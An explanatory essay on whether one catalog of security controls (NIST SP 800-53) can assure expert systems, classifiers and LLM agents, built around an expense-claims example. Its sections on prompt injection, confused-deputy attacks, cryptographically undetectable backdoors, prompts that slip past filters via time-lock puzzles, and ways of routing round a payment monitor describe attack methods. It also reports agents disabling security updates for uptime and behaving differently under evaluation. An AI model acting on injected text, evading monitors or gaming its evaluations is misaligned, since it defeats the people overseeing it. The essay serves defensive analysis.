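# Can one catalog of security controls cover expert systems, classifiers and autonomous AI agents?

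## Controls, assessments and three kinds of AI system

A security control is a safeguard that an organisation puts in place and an assessor can check, such as a lock on the server room, a rule about who may open which files, or a log of what administrators do. Organisations that run important software usually pick controls from a standard list, install them, and have an assessor check whether each one is present and working, rather than try to prove all of the software secure. The standard American list is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Federal agencies must use it, and NIST encourages state governments and private companies to consider it too.

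The approach dates back to at least 1970, when a task force of the US Defense Science Board, in a document that NIST still quotes, described computer security as a design problem that called for hardware, software, physical, personnel and administrative safeguards together. Some AI systems are harder to fit into this approach than others. Programs that apply hand-written rules have been around for decades, and so have trained models that sort or score their inputs. More recently, companies have begun connecting language models to email, files and payment systems and letting the models choose their own steps. Whether one list of controls can cover all of these depends a good deal on what the list is for.

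### One control, from its text to the evidence

NIST defines security controls as the safeguards an organisation uses to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of a system and its information, and to manage security risk. Those three terms mean, roughly, that outsiders cannot read the information, nobody can alter it improperly, and it is there when people need it. NIST's SP 800-53 is a control catalog, a standard list from which organisations select. It has 20 families with two-letter codes, such as AC for access control and AU for audit. Each entry has a control statement, a discussion, a list of related controls, optional enhancements and references. Many statements contain blanks, such as how often to repeat a review, which each organisation fills in. The assessor judges the work against the completed statement.

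In AC-6, least privilege, NIST tells organisations to give users, "or processes acting on behalf of users", only the access that their assigned tasks require. A payroll clerk, for example, gets access only to the payroll files. The phrase about processes extends the rule to programs, which lets an organisation apply it to an AI system. AC-6 also has ten enhancements. Under AC-6(7), the organisation reviews privileges at a set interval and removes those no longer needed. Under AC-6(9), it logs every use of a privileged function. AC-6(8) covers software that runs with higher privileges than the person running it, because that person may indirectly gain privileges nobody granted them.

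Few organisations would want the whole catalog, so they start from a baseline. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* defines a baseline as a predefined set of controls chosen for the needs of a group. It provides three security baselines, for systems of low, moderate and high impact (the damage a breach would do), and a separate privacy baseline. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, a searchable copy of the catalog, lists AC-6 in the moderate and high baselines. The organisation then tailors the baseline to its mission, threats and operating environment.

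An overlay is a published set of tailoring decisions for a whole class of systems. According to NIST's *Overlay Overview*, it may be a complete set of controls, enhancements and filled-in values, either derived from a baseline or built independently. NIST is developing a series of overlays for AI, called *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* since October 2026. Tailoring and overlays exist because, as NIST concedes, no single set of controls addresses every concern in every situation. The dispute is over whether one catalog can supply enough controls for both a fraud model and a payroll database, given sensible selection and adjustment, and nobody claims that the two need identical controls.

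Assessment means checking the controls. NIST (2022) issued the current edition of SP 800-53A, its guide for assessors, in January 2022 and patched it in November 2023. The guide has three methods: examine, interview and test. Examining means reviewing, inspecting or analysing documents, mechanisms or activities, according to wording reproduced in a set of study notes titled *800-53a*. Interviewing means holding discussions with people in the organisation. To test, assessors exercise a mechanism or activity under specified conditions and "compare actual with expected behavior", according to a copy of the definitions on the document-sharing site CSDN. Testing in this sense requires someone who can state the expected behaviour beforehand.

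For AC-6 the assessor has one thing to determine, whether the organisation really does limit access to what its tasks require. *AC - Access Control*, a web rendering of NIST's control data, lists where the evidence may come from:

- documents and records, including the access control policy, the list of access rights actually assigned, the system's configuration settings and its audit records
- people, including those who decide what access each task needs, the information-security staff and the system administrators
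- the mechanisms that enforce least privilege

An assessor might take the list of people who can approve payments, ask the finance manager why each person is on it, then log in as someone who is not on it and try to approve a payment.

A 2014 edition of NIST's *Special Publication 800-53A*, since superseded, let organisations choose which assessment methods to use and how much effort to put in. An assessor who only reads the policy and one who attempts the forbidden login may therefore both record AC-6 as satisfied, on very different evidence. The same edition described assessment as gathering information, not producing security.

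When NIST announced the 2022 edition, it said the purpose of an assessment was to verify that controls are in place, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired security and privacy outcomes. For AC-6, the desired outcome is that no person or program has more access than its task requires. An assessor checking AC-6 does not check whether the task then goes well, which varies a lot among AI systems.

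### Three ways to handle an expense claim

An office could automate the handling of its staff's expense claims with an expert system, a classifier or an agent. For each claim, an employee sends in a form with an amount, a category, a date and a line of explanation, and attaches a scanned receipt.

An expert system is a program that reaches conclusions by applying rules people wrote. A finance department might write three rules: approve a meal claim of $50 or less if it has a receipt, send a larger one to the manager, and refuse any claim more than 90 days old. The program compares the facts on the claim form with each rule's conditions. When a rule's conditions are met, the program draws that rule's conclusion, which other rules can then use. It continues until the result is to approve, refuse or refer the claim. An ordinary payment program then pays the approved claims. A four-month-old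 claim for a $40 meal with a receipt meets the conditions of both the first and third rules, so somebody has to decide which rule takes priority. But when the system wrongly approves a claim, the office can trace the result to a rule that a person wrote and can change.

A classifier is a trained model that maps an input to a score or to one of a fixed set of labels. The office uses one to look for fraud. It collects several years of past claims, each marked honest or fraudulent, and a training program adjusts the model's numerical weights until its scores separate the two groups as well as possible. The model then takes each new claim as a row of numbers (the amount, the category, the day of the week, how often the employee files claims) and outputs a score between 0 and 1, which is the only thing it can do. Claims that score above a threshold, say 0.8, go to a clerk. People chose the data,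 the labels and the threshold, but nobody wrote the rule that gives a Friday taxi ride a score of 0.83. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* puts classification under predictive AI, which also covers credit underwriting and résumé review.

An agent is a language model that is connected to tools and chooses its own steps towards a goal. The model produces text one fragment at a time, drawing each fragment from probabilities it computes from all the text so far. Some of that text consists of tool calls, which are requests for outside software to do things such as open a receipt, send an email or make a payment. The surrounding program carries out each request, adds the result to the text and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer or the program stops it. The office could use a single paragraph to instruct the agent to process claims under the attached policy, ask staff for anything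 missing and pay what is due. The agent might then open a receipt, find it illegible, email the employee, read the reply and pay the claim.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, lists the handling of underspecified objectives as one difference between agents and earlier language-model systems. In the expenses office, "what is due" is such an objective. The agent wrote its email to the employee itself, and nobody could list in advance all the emails it might send.

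| | Expert system | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the behaviour | People, rule by rule | Nobody directly; training fitted it to examples that people chose | Nobody directly; training shaped the model, and people wrote its instructions and tools |
| Possible outputs | Closed: approve, refuse, refer | Closed: a score from 0 to 1 | Open: any text, and any sequence of permitted tool calls |
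| Does it act? | Only through a fixed payment step | No; a clerk follows up | Yes; it emails staff and pays |
| What "static" means | Same rules until someone edits them | Same weights until someone retrains it | Possibly the same weights, but new text and tool results at every step |

All three kinds of system can be static as files, although people sometimes call the two older kinds static and agents dynamic. An agent's language model may keep the same weights for months, just as a rule base may go months without an edit. For an expert system or a classifier, an unchanged file normally means that the same claim gets the same result. But an agent's next step depends on everything in the model's input, including emails from strangers and whatever its tools have returned, and often on a random draw as well. An accurate record that nobody has changed the model therefore helps the office predict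 an agent's behavior much less than it would for the other two.

### Prompt injection and disposition

A language model receives its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, and the agent then follows them. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of phishing emails whose instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In the expenses office, an employee could add a line of pale grey text to a scanned receipt, saying that the finance director has already approved the claim at ten times the amount. The agent would take in that line as part of the text it uses to work out its next step. The rule base has no rule that refers to such a line, and the classifier takes in a row of numbers, so a forger can at most shift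 its score. Lying about the amount works on both of these systems, as it does on a human clerk.

The employee has no right to make payments but the agent does, so an employee who can steer the agent can in effect make payments. AC-6(8) addresses the same danger, but here it is harder to prevent through configuration. The Australian Signals Directorate calls this pattern a "confused deputy" and gives a similar example, in which a procurement agent has broad access to an organisation's financial systems. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent's access to modify contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out every recorded action.

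Things can also go wrong without an attacker because of a model's disposition, which is how it tends to act across situations, including ones nobody has tested. In another of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they force reboots. The expenses agent might accept illegible receipts when the queue is long and its instructions stress speed. No document or configuration setting records such a tendency, so the office has to infer it from behaviour in a sample of situations, and the agencies warn that agents may behave differently while being evaluated. A classifier has dispositions in a more limited sense. It may score one department's claims too high, but its output is a single number, so the office can at least compare scores with outcomes. An expert system's tendencies follow from rules that people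 can read.

### Applying a catalog and assuring a system

AC-6 can be applied to each version of the office. The rule base gets an account that can read claims and record one of three results. The classifier's account can read claims and write a score. The agent's account can read claims and receipts, exchange email with staff, and make payments of up to $500 from one bank account. In every case an assessor can examine the permissions, interview the finance manager about them, and try a forbidden action with the system's own credentials, and all three systems pass. NIST meant the catalog to work this way. It writes that the controls are, with few exceptions, technology-neutral, and it presents them as a foundation for managing risk to AI "using methods similar to those required for any type of software".

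The three passes do not give the same assurance, however. For the rule base, AC-6 works together with rules that anyone in the office can read, and together they determine most of what can happen to a claim. For the agent, AC-6 limits any one payment to $500 and confines the damage to one account. That limit is useful, but it does not establish whether any given payment is right. The agent needs payment access to do its job, so least privilege cannot remove that access. If the agent accepts the forged receipt, the money goes out through an authorised account, as part of an assigned task, and the payment is properly logged.

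A reasonable argument for the catalog is that organisations have long used controls to manage clerks, whose dispositions also cannot be read from a configuration file. Separation of duties (AC-5) is meant to stop one person from abusing a privilege without an accomplice, and NIST recommends logging privileged functions partly because authorised users sometimes misuse them. If such measures are enough for a clerk who may be dishonest, they may be enough for an agent. How far the comparison holds is an empirical question. Few clerks would obey an instruction printed in grey text on a receipt, as an agent might, and the Australian Signals Directorate cautions that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always carry over to agents.

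NIST uses "assurance" to mean the measure of confidence that a system's protective functions work as intended and produce the desired outcome, relative to the system's security and privacy requirements. It adds that measures of trustworthiness are meaningful only to the extent that those requirements are complete, well-defined and open to accurate assessment. A requirement that no account hold payment rights its task does not need comes close to that standard. Any finance department would also want an agent to pay only what the policy allows, whatever the agent reads, but it is much less clear that anyone can assess that requirement, by proof or by testing.

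A catalog applies to a system if an organisation can implement its controls there and an assessor can check them. It assures the system if passing those checks gives good grounds for believing that the system will not do the harm its owners worry about. A catalog can apply to a system without assuring it, and assurance comes in degrees, since a set of controls might make large losses unlikely but do little about small ones, or stop intruders but not reduce the agent's own mistakes. For expert systems, classifiers and agents alike, the question is which harms become less likely once every selected control has passed, and which remain about as likely as before.

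## What can be proved, enforced or measured in principle

Some limits on what a control can assure come from logic and arithmetic, so rewriting the catalog would not remove them. To gain confidence that a system will not do some harm, an organisation can block the harm whenever the system attempts it, prove beforehand that the system never will, or run the system many times and count the failures. All three work well for a limit on payments. But the expenses office most wants its agent to pay only what the policy allows, regardless of what the agent reads. Blocking and proof mostly cannot assure this, and counting failures provides weaker evidence than it appears to.

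### What a monitor can stop

The standard device for blocking a program's actions is a reference monitor, a component outside the program that allows or refuses every action by fixed rules. In the expenses office, it would sit between the agent and the bank. When the agent produces a tool call for a payment, the monitor checks the call against its rules, then passes it on or blocks it. Every payment must go through the monitor (security engineers call this complete mediation), and the agent must have no way to alter the monitor's rules or memory. Engineers traditionally add that the monitor should be small enough to check thoroughly. None of this requires the language model to be trustworthy or understood.

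*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out which policies a monitor can enforce, where a monitor is any mechanism that watches a program's steps as it runs and stops it when the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most access control in operating systems are monitors in this sense. Compilers and theorem provers are not, because they analyse the program's text to learn about all its possible runs. A monitor has information only about the current run so far, not about what the program will do later or would have done with different input.

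Schneider derived three conditions that a policy must meet before a monitor can enforce it:

1. Each run complies or fails on its own, without comparison to other runs.
2. A run that has broken the policy stays broken whatever happens later. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot count on a later repair.
3. A run that breaks the policy does so after a finite number of steps, so that there is a moment at which to stop it.

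Computer scientists call policies that meet these conditions safety properties. As Basin et al. (2012) explain, the sequence of actions is enough to decide whether a run complies with such a policy, and nothing bad happens at any point in a compliant run. Later theorists have shown that a more powerful monitor, which can suppress a program's actions or insert new ones, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

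"No payment above $500 without approval" is a safety property because an unapproved payment of, say, $700 breaks the rule at the step where the agent requests the money, and no later event changes that. To enforce the rule, the monitor keeps a list of claims the manager has approved. It allows any payment of $500 or less, and stops the agent if it requests a larger payment for a claim that is not on the list. The rule holds whether the agent is honest, confused or controlled by an attacker.

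The agent could still pay a $700 claim as two payments of $350, so the monitor should also limit the running total for each claim, and perhaps for each day. These limits are safety properties too. The approval has to reach the monitor through a channel that the agent cannot write to, and "payment" has to cover every way of moving money. Schneider makes this last point about a policy against sending messages, since some ways to send one may be "buried deep within the bowels of the target". The expenses agent could email the accounts clerk and ask her to make the payment by hand, and the monitor would then receive no payment request from the agent.

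"No leak of information" fails the first condition. Suppose the agent reads the salary file and then emails a supplier, "We will reply on Thursday." If the agent would have written Thursday whatever the file contained, nothing leaks. If it writes Thursday when the director earns more than $200,000 and Friday when she earns less, the supplier can learn something about her salary. The record of this run is the same in both cases, and the monitor can't tell them apart because they differ only in runs that never took place.

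In practice, a monitor can enforce a stricter rule that implies the one the office wants. Schneider's example is a ban on sending any message after reading a file, which needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". That rule prevents the leak, but it also blocks every harmless email the agent would have sent afterwards. In the extreme case, a monitor that permits nothing enforces every safety property. Blocking harmless messages is tolerable for a payroll program that rarely needs to write to anyone, but much more disruptive for an agent whose job is to read documents from some people and write to others about them.

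Monitors are also better at preventing actions than at causing them. "Every valid claim eventually gets paid" is not a safety property, because however long a claim has waited, the agent might still pay it tomorrow. Adding a ten-day deadline makes it a safety property, but to enforce it the monitor would have to stop time from passing, which it can't do. In a similar example from Schneider about online commerce, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver.

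"The agent intends what the user intended" is even harder to establish, because it is not a property of the record. An agent might pay a hotel $180 because the travel policy covers the stay, or because it followed a hidden instruction on the invoice. The tool call and the log entry would be identical in both cases. An office that also keeps the text the agent read and any reasoning it wrote out has better evidence of which happened, but it is still guessing. The user also never wrote down a complete account of what she intended.

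Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) ran into the same problem in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, when they built a single formal model to cover classifiers, chatbots and agents. They hold that in complex, multi-purpose systems neither the correctness nor the usefulness of an answer can be defined algorithmically. For example, if a user asks which meeting is next, "the one after your current meeting" is correct but useless. Their definition of security therefore assumes that someone else will supply a yes-or-no test of whether a result is acceptable. Anyone could write that test for the payment limit in a line of code, but nobody has written one for "pay what is due".

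*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026), a design for AI agents that delegate tasks to one another in US federal agencies, shows the same split. It defines seven properties and enforces six of them with ordinary software. For instance, no agent can pass on more authority than it received, and each call must be on a list of permitted ones. Each delegation record also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous record, so altering an old record breaks every later link. Patil ran an automated check of these six properties over 2.7 million possible states of the design and found no violation, but notes that the guarantees depend on correct implementation. For the seventh property, that a delegated task still serves the original request, Patil had to use a trained language classifier. It caught 1.7% of malicious delegations off the shelf and 88.3% after fine-tuning on 190 examples.

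### What someone can prove about a program

A program needs no monitor if someone can prove in advance that it never breaks the policy. Proof can also cover policies that a monitor cannot enforce, such as the absence of leaks, because a proof can deal with all possible runs together.

No checker can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever pay more than $500, although this can be proved for some programs. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on the program's own text. If the checker outputs "never", the program pays $501. If it outputs "yes", the program exits and pays nothing. The checker is wrong in both cases. Alan Turing used a similar argument in 1936 to show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem, from the 1950s, extends the conclusion to every non-trivial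 question about what programs compute. Computer scientists call such questions undecidable.

The theorem concerns a single method that must be right about all programs, so people can still prove things about a particular program. The office's expert system has three rules, and if the rule that refuses old claims takes priority, a few lines are enough to prove that the system never approves a claim more than 90 days old. Checking tools can also answer "don't know", and programmers can write code in a style that makes a definite answer more likely.

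Undecidability is also a less serious obstacle for a trained model than the model's size and the lack of a precise statement to prove about it. A network with fixed weights and a limited input length has a finite number of possible inputs, so in principle someone could try them all. In practice, a language model that reads 100,000 fragments of text, each from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10<sup>500,000</sup> possible inputs. Undecidability is more relevant to an agent that loops and stores notes in outside files, because such an agent is closer to a general program. Patil uses Rice's theorem to explain why fixed rules cannot verify intent, but only as an analogy, and he says that he has no formal reduction. Research on deliberately hidden flaws also shows that even a determined inspection of a model can fail.

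### Backdoors that an inspection cannot find

A backdoor in a model is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows a secret change the output at will. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on held-back applications and finds it accurate. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few low-order digits in the requested amount, and it sells this service to applicants.

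Their general method works on any classifier and relies on digital signatures. A signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The company adds a component to the classifier that treats some inconspicuous digits of each application as a signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the component flips the decision. Otherwise, the ordinary classifier decides. A bank that can only submit applications and look at the answers would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the original and altered classifiers differ, so it could test for years without finding one. Even if the bank caught some of the doctored applications, it could not use them to make new ones.

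The bank could look for the component if it had access to the classifier's internals. An audit with such access is called white-box, and one without it is called black-box. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that a white-box auditor, who has every weight and the training data, can run every check that a black-box auditor can, and more. Goldwasser and her co-authors proved a narrower result for white-box auditors, about certain simple networks that start from random weights. The dishonest company runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Distinguishing the resulting model from one trained honestly would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve.

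It is less clear how far this extends to models in use today. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box result covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, and pre-trained models do not fit that description. Other researchers have extended the result to language models using program obfuscation, a technique that is far too inefficient to use in practice.

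In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (July 2026) extended the result to a large class of deep networks. The first layer must be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers must not magnify or shrink differences very much, and the inputs must be whole numbers within a range. Under those conditions, the honest and tampered models are so close statistically that no algorithm can reliably tell them apart, however much computing power it has. Unlike the bank's backdoor, this one lets the trainer add a secret pattern to an input while hardly changing the output. They also report a weakness in one of the 2022 constructions that lets an outsider without the key do better than the person who holds it.

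None of these constructions gives the large language models that run agents a practical backdoor that is provably undetectable to an auditor who has the weights. But many organisations that use agents rent the model from a provider and can only query it, and the theory is most discouraging for auditors with this black-box access.

Defenders have better prospects against outsiders who tamper with training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training plants a secret trigger rule, it has learned that rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same procedure. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. With an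 easily learned secret, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and with a cryptographically hard one both stayed at chance level. The defender needs a supply of known triggers, which may be difficult to get. The argument does not apply to a trainer who sets the weights or the random numbers directly, as in the 2022 work.

Much depends on who trained the model and how, which an assessor can investigate. Goldwasser and her co-authors suggest verified training, in which the client supplies the random numbers or the trainer proves that it drew them fairly. They concede that this suits a client who is only renting computing power, and that it is much harder to arrange when the trainer also supplies the expertise. Their other remedies are weaker. Further training by the client does not remove the signature-based backdoor, and adding random noise to inputs helps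 only if the client knows how large the doctored changes are. An untrusted trainer could also undermine certificates of robustness by delivering a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a nearby version that fools it.

### Why a filter cannot always catch a bad prompt

The office might put a filter in front of the agent to catch forged receipts before the model reads them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, such a filter can't always be made to work without access to the model's internals.

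Their main proof uses time-lock puzzles. Anyone can lock a message into such a puzzle quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computing time, say ten seconds, with no shortcut. The attacker locks a harmful instruction into a puzzle, then uses a text generator to hide the puzzle in an ordinary-looking prompt. The generator normally uses random numbers to help pick each word. The attacker replaces those numbers with the puzzle's digits, so the choice of words encodes the puzzle. The model recovers the digits from the prompt, takes ten seconds to solve the puzzle and follows the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one. Letting the filter reword prompts as well as reject them does not always help.

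Ball and her co-authors accept that the model they construct, which solves puzzles hidden in its users' choice of words, may be contrived, but they reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often come before real attacks. Their assumption that the filter is faster than the model seems fair, because an organisation with a filter as capable as the model would have to explain why it trusted the filter. The theorem establishes only that some models defeat all fast filters, not how often attackers get past the filters that companies use.

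Ball and colleagues show that, for some models and standards of harm, no efficient output filter can separate harmful outputs from safe ones, even with more computing time than the model had. This matters when harm is difficult to judge from the text, as in their example of a complex business plan that would cut costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They note that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. A tool call for a $700 payment without approval is easy to recognise, and the monitor can block it without assessing why the agent made it. Their results therefore count against filters that have to judge a text's meaning or consequences, but do not weaken fixed limits on actions.

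### The code around the model

Meanwhile, proving properties of ordinary software became much easier. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, used Anthropic's language model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), such work had previously taken years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most projects.

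Anthropic started with existing fuzz tests, small programs that feed a library many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A clean fuzz test covers only the inputs it tried. Anthropic turned each test into a statement about all inputs up to a certain size, and Claude then had to prove the statement for the compiled program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and establish that, for any input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks.

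The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. In the process, Claude found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

Nobody has to read 180 million lines to trust the result, because a proof checker, in this case the core of a system called Rocq, checks every step and rejects any that does not follow. Kleppmann had argued in *Prediction* (December 2025) that this makes proof-writing one of the best uses for language models, since it does not matter if they produce nonsense along the way. The arrangement partly resembles a reference monitor, in that a small, fixed program examines everything the model produces, so nobody needs to rely on the model's good behaviour.

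People still have to trust the statement that Claude proved. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. The 123-library proofs assume a program that runs as a single thread on a standard model of a RISC-V processor with Linux. OpenNET lists multithreading, dynamic linking and misbehaving hardware among the things the proofs leave out. Wayne (2026), in *What TLA+ can and can't check*, made a related complaint that September, when enthusiasm for AI-written verification had surged: "to verify a property, we need to have a property to verify".

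For the expenses office, many useful properties now look practical to prove. Someone could plausibly prove that the program that reads receipts never crashes on a malformed file, that the monitor never passes an unapproved payment of more than $500, and that the logging program only adds entries. A control catalog already covers these parts of the system, and a proof would be better evidence than an assessor's single attempt at a forbidden payment. But a verified receipt reader would still, correctly, pass the line of pale grey text to the model unchanged. To prove that the model then ignores that line, someone would need an exact definition of a payment that is due, covering every receipt and email the agent might read, and a way to reason about billions of weights, and the October work supplies neither.

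### Counting failures

That leaves testing. Suppose that on each task the agent has some unknown probability *p* of making a payment it should not, and that the tasks are independent of one another. The chance of getting through *n* tasks without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The office runs *n* tests, sees no failures, and wants to know how large *p* could still be. A common convention is to rule out any value of *p* that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value that survives satisfies

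(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. "95% confidence" in these bounds means that if the true rate were at or above the bound, a run of this many tests would have no failures at most one time in 20.

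Patil's full set of checks, for example, missed none of the 150 attacks in his benchmark. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 2% on the miss rate. Patil reports 2.5% because he uses a two-sided interval, which halves the 5% error probability used in the calculation.

Under the rule, excluding rare failures takes a very large number of trials. To bound the failure rate at one in a million, the office needs about three million trials without a failure, which would take nearly six years at one trial a minute on a single machine. If one trial fails, the office needs about 4.7 million trials in total to reach the same bound.

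Small failure rates add up over ordinary use. If the agent fails on 0.1% of tasks, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tasks (1 − 0.999<sup>1,000</sup>). An office that handles 1,000 claims a month should expect about one bad payment a month. Even 3,000 tests without a failure are only just enough to exclude a rate that high.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the tasks the agent will face. A test team can easily lose independence without noticing. If it generates 3,000 claims from 30 templates, and claims from the same template tend to succeed or fail together, the team has closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. The upper bound is then nearly 10%, about a hundred times higher than the one the team would report.

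Adversaries undermine the calculation more, because they do not pick their inputs at random. An attacker who can try 10,000 variations of a forged receipt, each with a 0.1% chance of working, is almost certain to find one that works, and can then reuse it. Patil's results include a mild version of this. The intent check let through 20 of 23 attacks that he had reworded in sophisticated ways. That figure seems to be for the intent check alone, so it does not directly contradict the 0 out of 150 for the full set of checks. But it suggests that a clean score on one collection of attacks may reveal little about attacks that are worded differently. The signature-based backdoor is the extreme case. Doctored inputs are so rare that random testing would almost never hit one, so the office would record a perfect score for a model whose trainer can make it fail at will.

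Conditions also change. The agent may meet a new format of receipt, a longer queue at the end of the year or an additional tool, and the old trials do not represent kinds of task they did not include. Some models also detect when they are being tested, which makes the tests unrepresentative in a way that is hard to correct. When the provider updates the model, the count of clean trials goes back to zero, unless someone can argue that the update did not change the relevant behaviour. Classifiers have the same problem after retraining. With an expert system, the office can read the edited rule and redo the proof.

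Estimates are more useful when a monitor limits the loss from each failure. If the monitor caps payments at $500 each and $2,000 a day, an agent that fails far more often than the tests suggested can still lose at most $2,000 a day. To limit its losses, the office then relies on the monitor working, which it can check very well, rather than on its estimate of the model's behaviour, which is only rough. This method works only for harms that the office can prevent by limiting actions. A cap on payments, for example, doesn't stop the agent from sending an employee a rude or misleading email.

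The table lists the strongest assurance that seems available for each property. A monitor can block an isolated system's unapproved connections, but it cannot rule out leaks through the messages it permits.

| Property | Expert system | Classifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access: the system takes no action outside its permissions | Enforcement, by a monitor whose code someone can prove correct | Enforcement, as for the expert system | Enforcement, as for the expert system |
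| Log integrity: nobody can alter or delete an entry unnoticed | Enforcement, with proof possible for the logging code | Enforcement, as for the expert system | Enforcement, as for the expert system |
| Isolation: the system reaches other systems only through the monitor | Enforcement | Enforcement | Enforcement |
| Input robustness: misleading input does not produce a wrong result | Proof that only the facts named in the rules matter; none that those facts are true | Proof for small changes to particular inputs; otherwise a statistical estimate | Statistical estimate for familiar inputs; none against new attacks |
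| Goal-following: the system does what its owners wanted | Proof that it follows the written rules; none that the rules express what the owners wanted | Statistical estimate, from comparing scores with later outcomes | Statistical estimate for tasks like those tested; none elsewhere |

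## The record of expert systems and classifiers

By the 1990s, engineers had written expert systems for cancer clinics and nuclear plants and had to decide what evidence would show that the programs were fit to use. Banks and makers of medical devices later faced the same question about trained classifiers. Both groups found methods that worked reasonably well, but these depended on features that agents lack.

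### Checking rules against each other

*An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a program that looks for mistakes in a set of rules without running the rules on any case. The program was built for ONCOCIN, a Stanford expert system that advised doctors on patients in experimental cancer treatment.

The method is easy to follow with expense claims. Suppose the office's rules for meals have grown to five:

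1. If the amount is $50 or less and there is a receipt, approve.
2. If the amount is over $50, refer to the manager.
3. If the claim is more than 90 days old, refuse.
4. If the amount is $50 or less, there is a receipt, and the claim is at most 90 days old, approve.
5. If the claim is marked urgent, refer to the manager.

The checker collects the facts that the rules depend on, lists every combination of their values, and works out which rules apply to each. Rules 1 to 4 depend on three facts with two values each, which makes eight combinations.

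| Amount | Receipt | Age | Rules that apply | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 or less | Yes | 90 days or less | 1 and 4, both approve | Redundancy |
| $50 or less | Yes | Over 90 days | 1 approves, 3 refuses | Conflict |
| $50 or less | No | 90 days or less | None | Missing rule |
| $50 or less | No | Over 90 days | 3 refuses | None |
| Over $50 | Yes | 90 days or less | 2 refers | None |
| Over $50 | Yes | Over 90 days | 2 refers, 3 refuses | Conflict |
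| Over $50 | No | 90 days or less | 2 refers | None |
| Over $50 | No | Over 90 days | 2 refers, 3 refuses | Conflict |

All three conflicts involve old claims, and giving rule 3 priority resolves them. Rule 4 is a narrower version of rule 1 and adds nothing to it, which Suwa and colleagues call subsumption. No rule covers a recent, cheap meal that has no receipt.

Rule 5 is unreachable, because the claim form has no box for urgency and no other rule marks a claim as urgent. The 1982 program did not look for unreachable rules, but a later tool called COVER did, according to Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering*, a review of how well such checks work. CHECK, a program for rule bases built with Lockheed's expert-system software, also searched for circular chains, according to *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*. The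 office's rules would form a circular chain if one rule treated a claim as eligible once it was verified, and another treated it as verified once it was eligible.

Suwa and colleagues regarded only one kind of finding, a conflict, as certain to be an error. Redundant rules may do no harm until somebody edits one and forgets the other, although they make a system that adds up evidence count the same evidence twice. Some of the missing rules cover combinations that never occur. The program therefore displayed its findings for a specialist to review.

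In one example, the program checked seven ONCOCIN rules that set the dose of a chemotherapy drug. It found a conflict, a redundancy and two combinations of conditions that no rule covered. It could also draft a missing rule in English with the conditions filled in, but it left the dose blank because only a cancer specialist could supply it.

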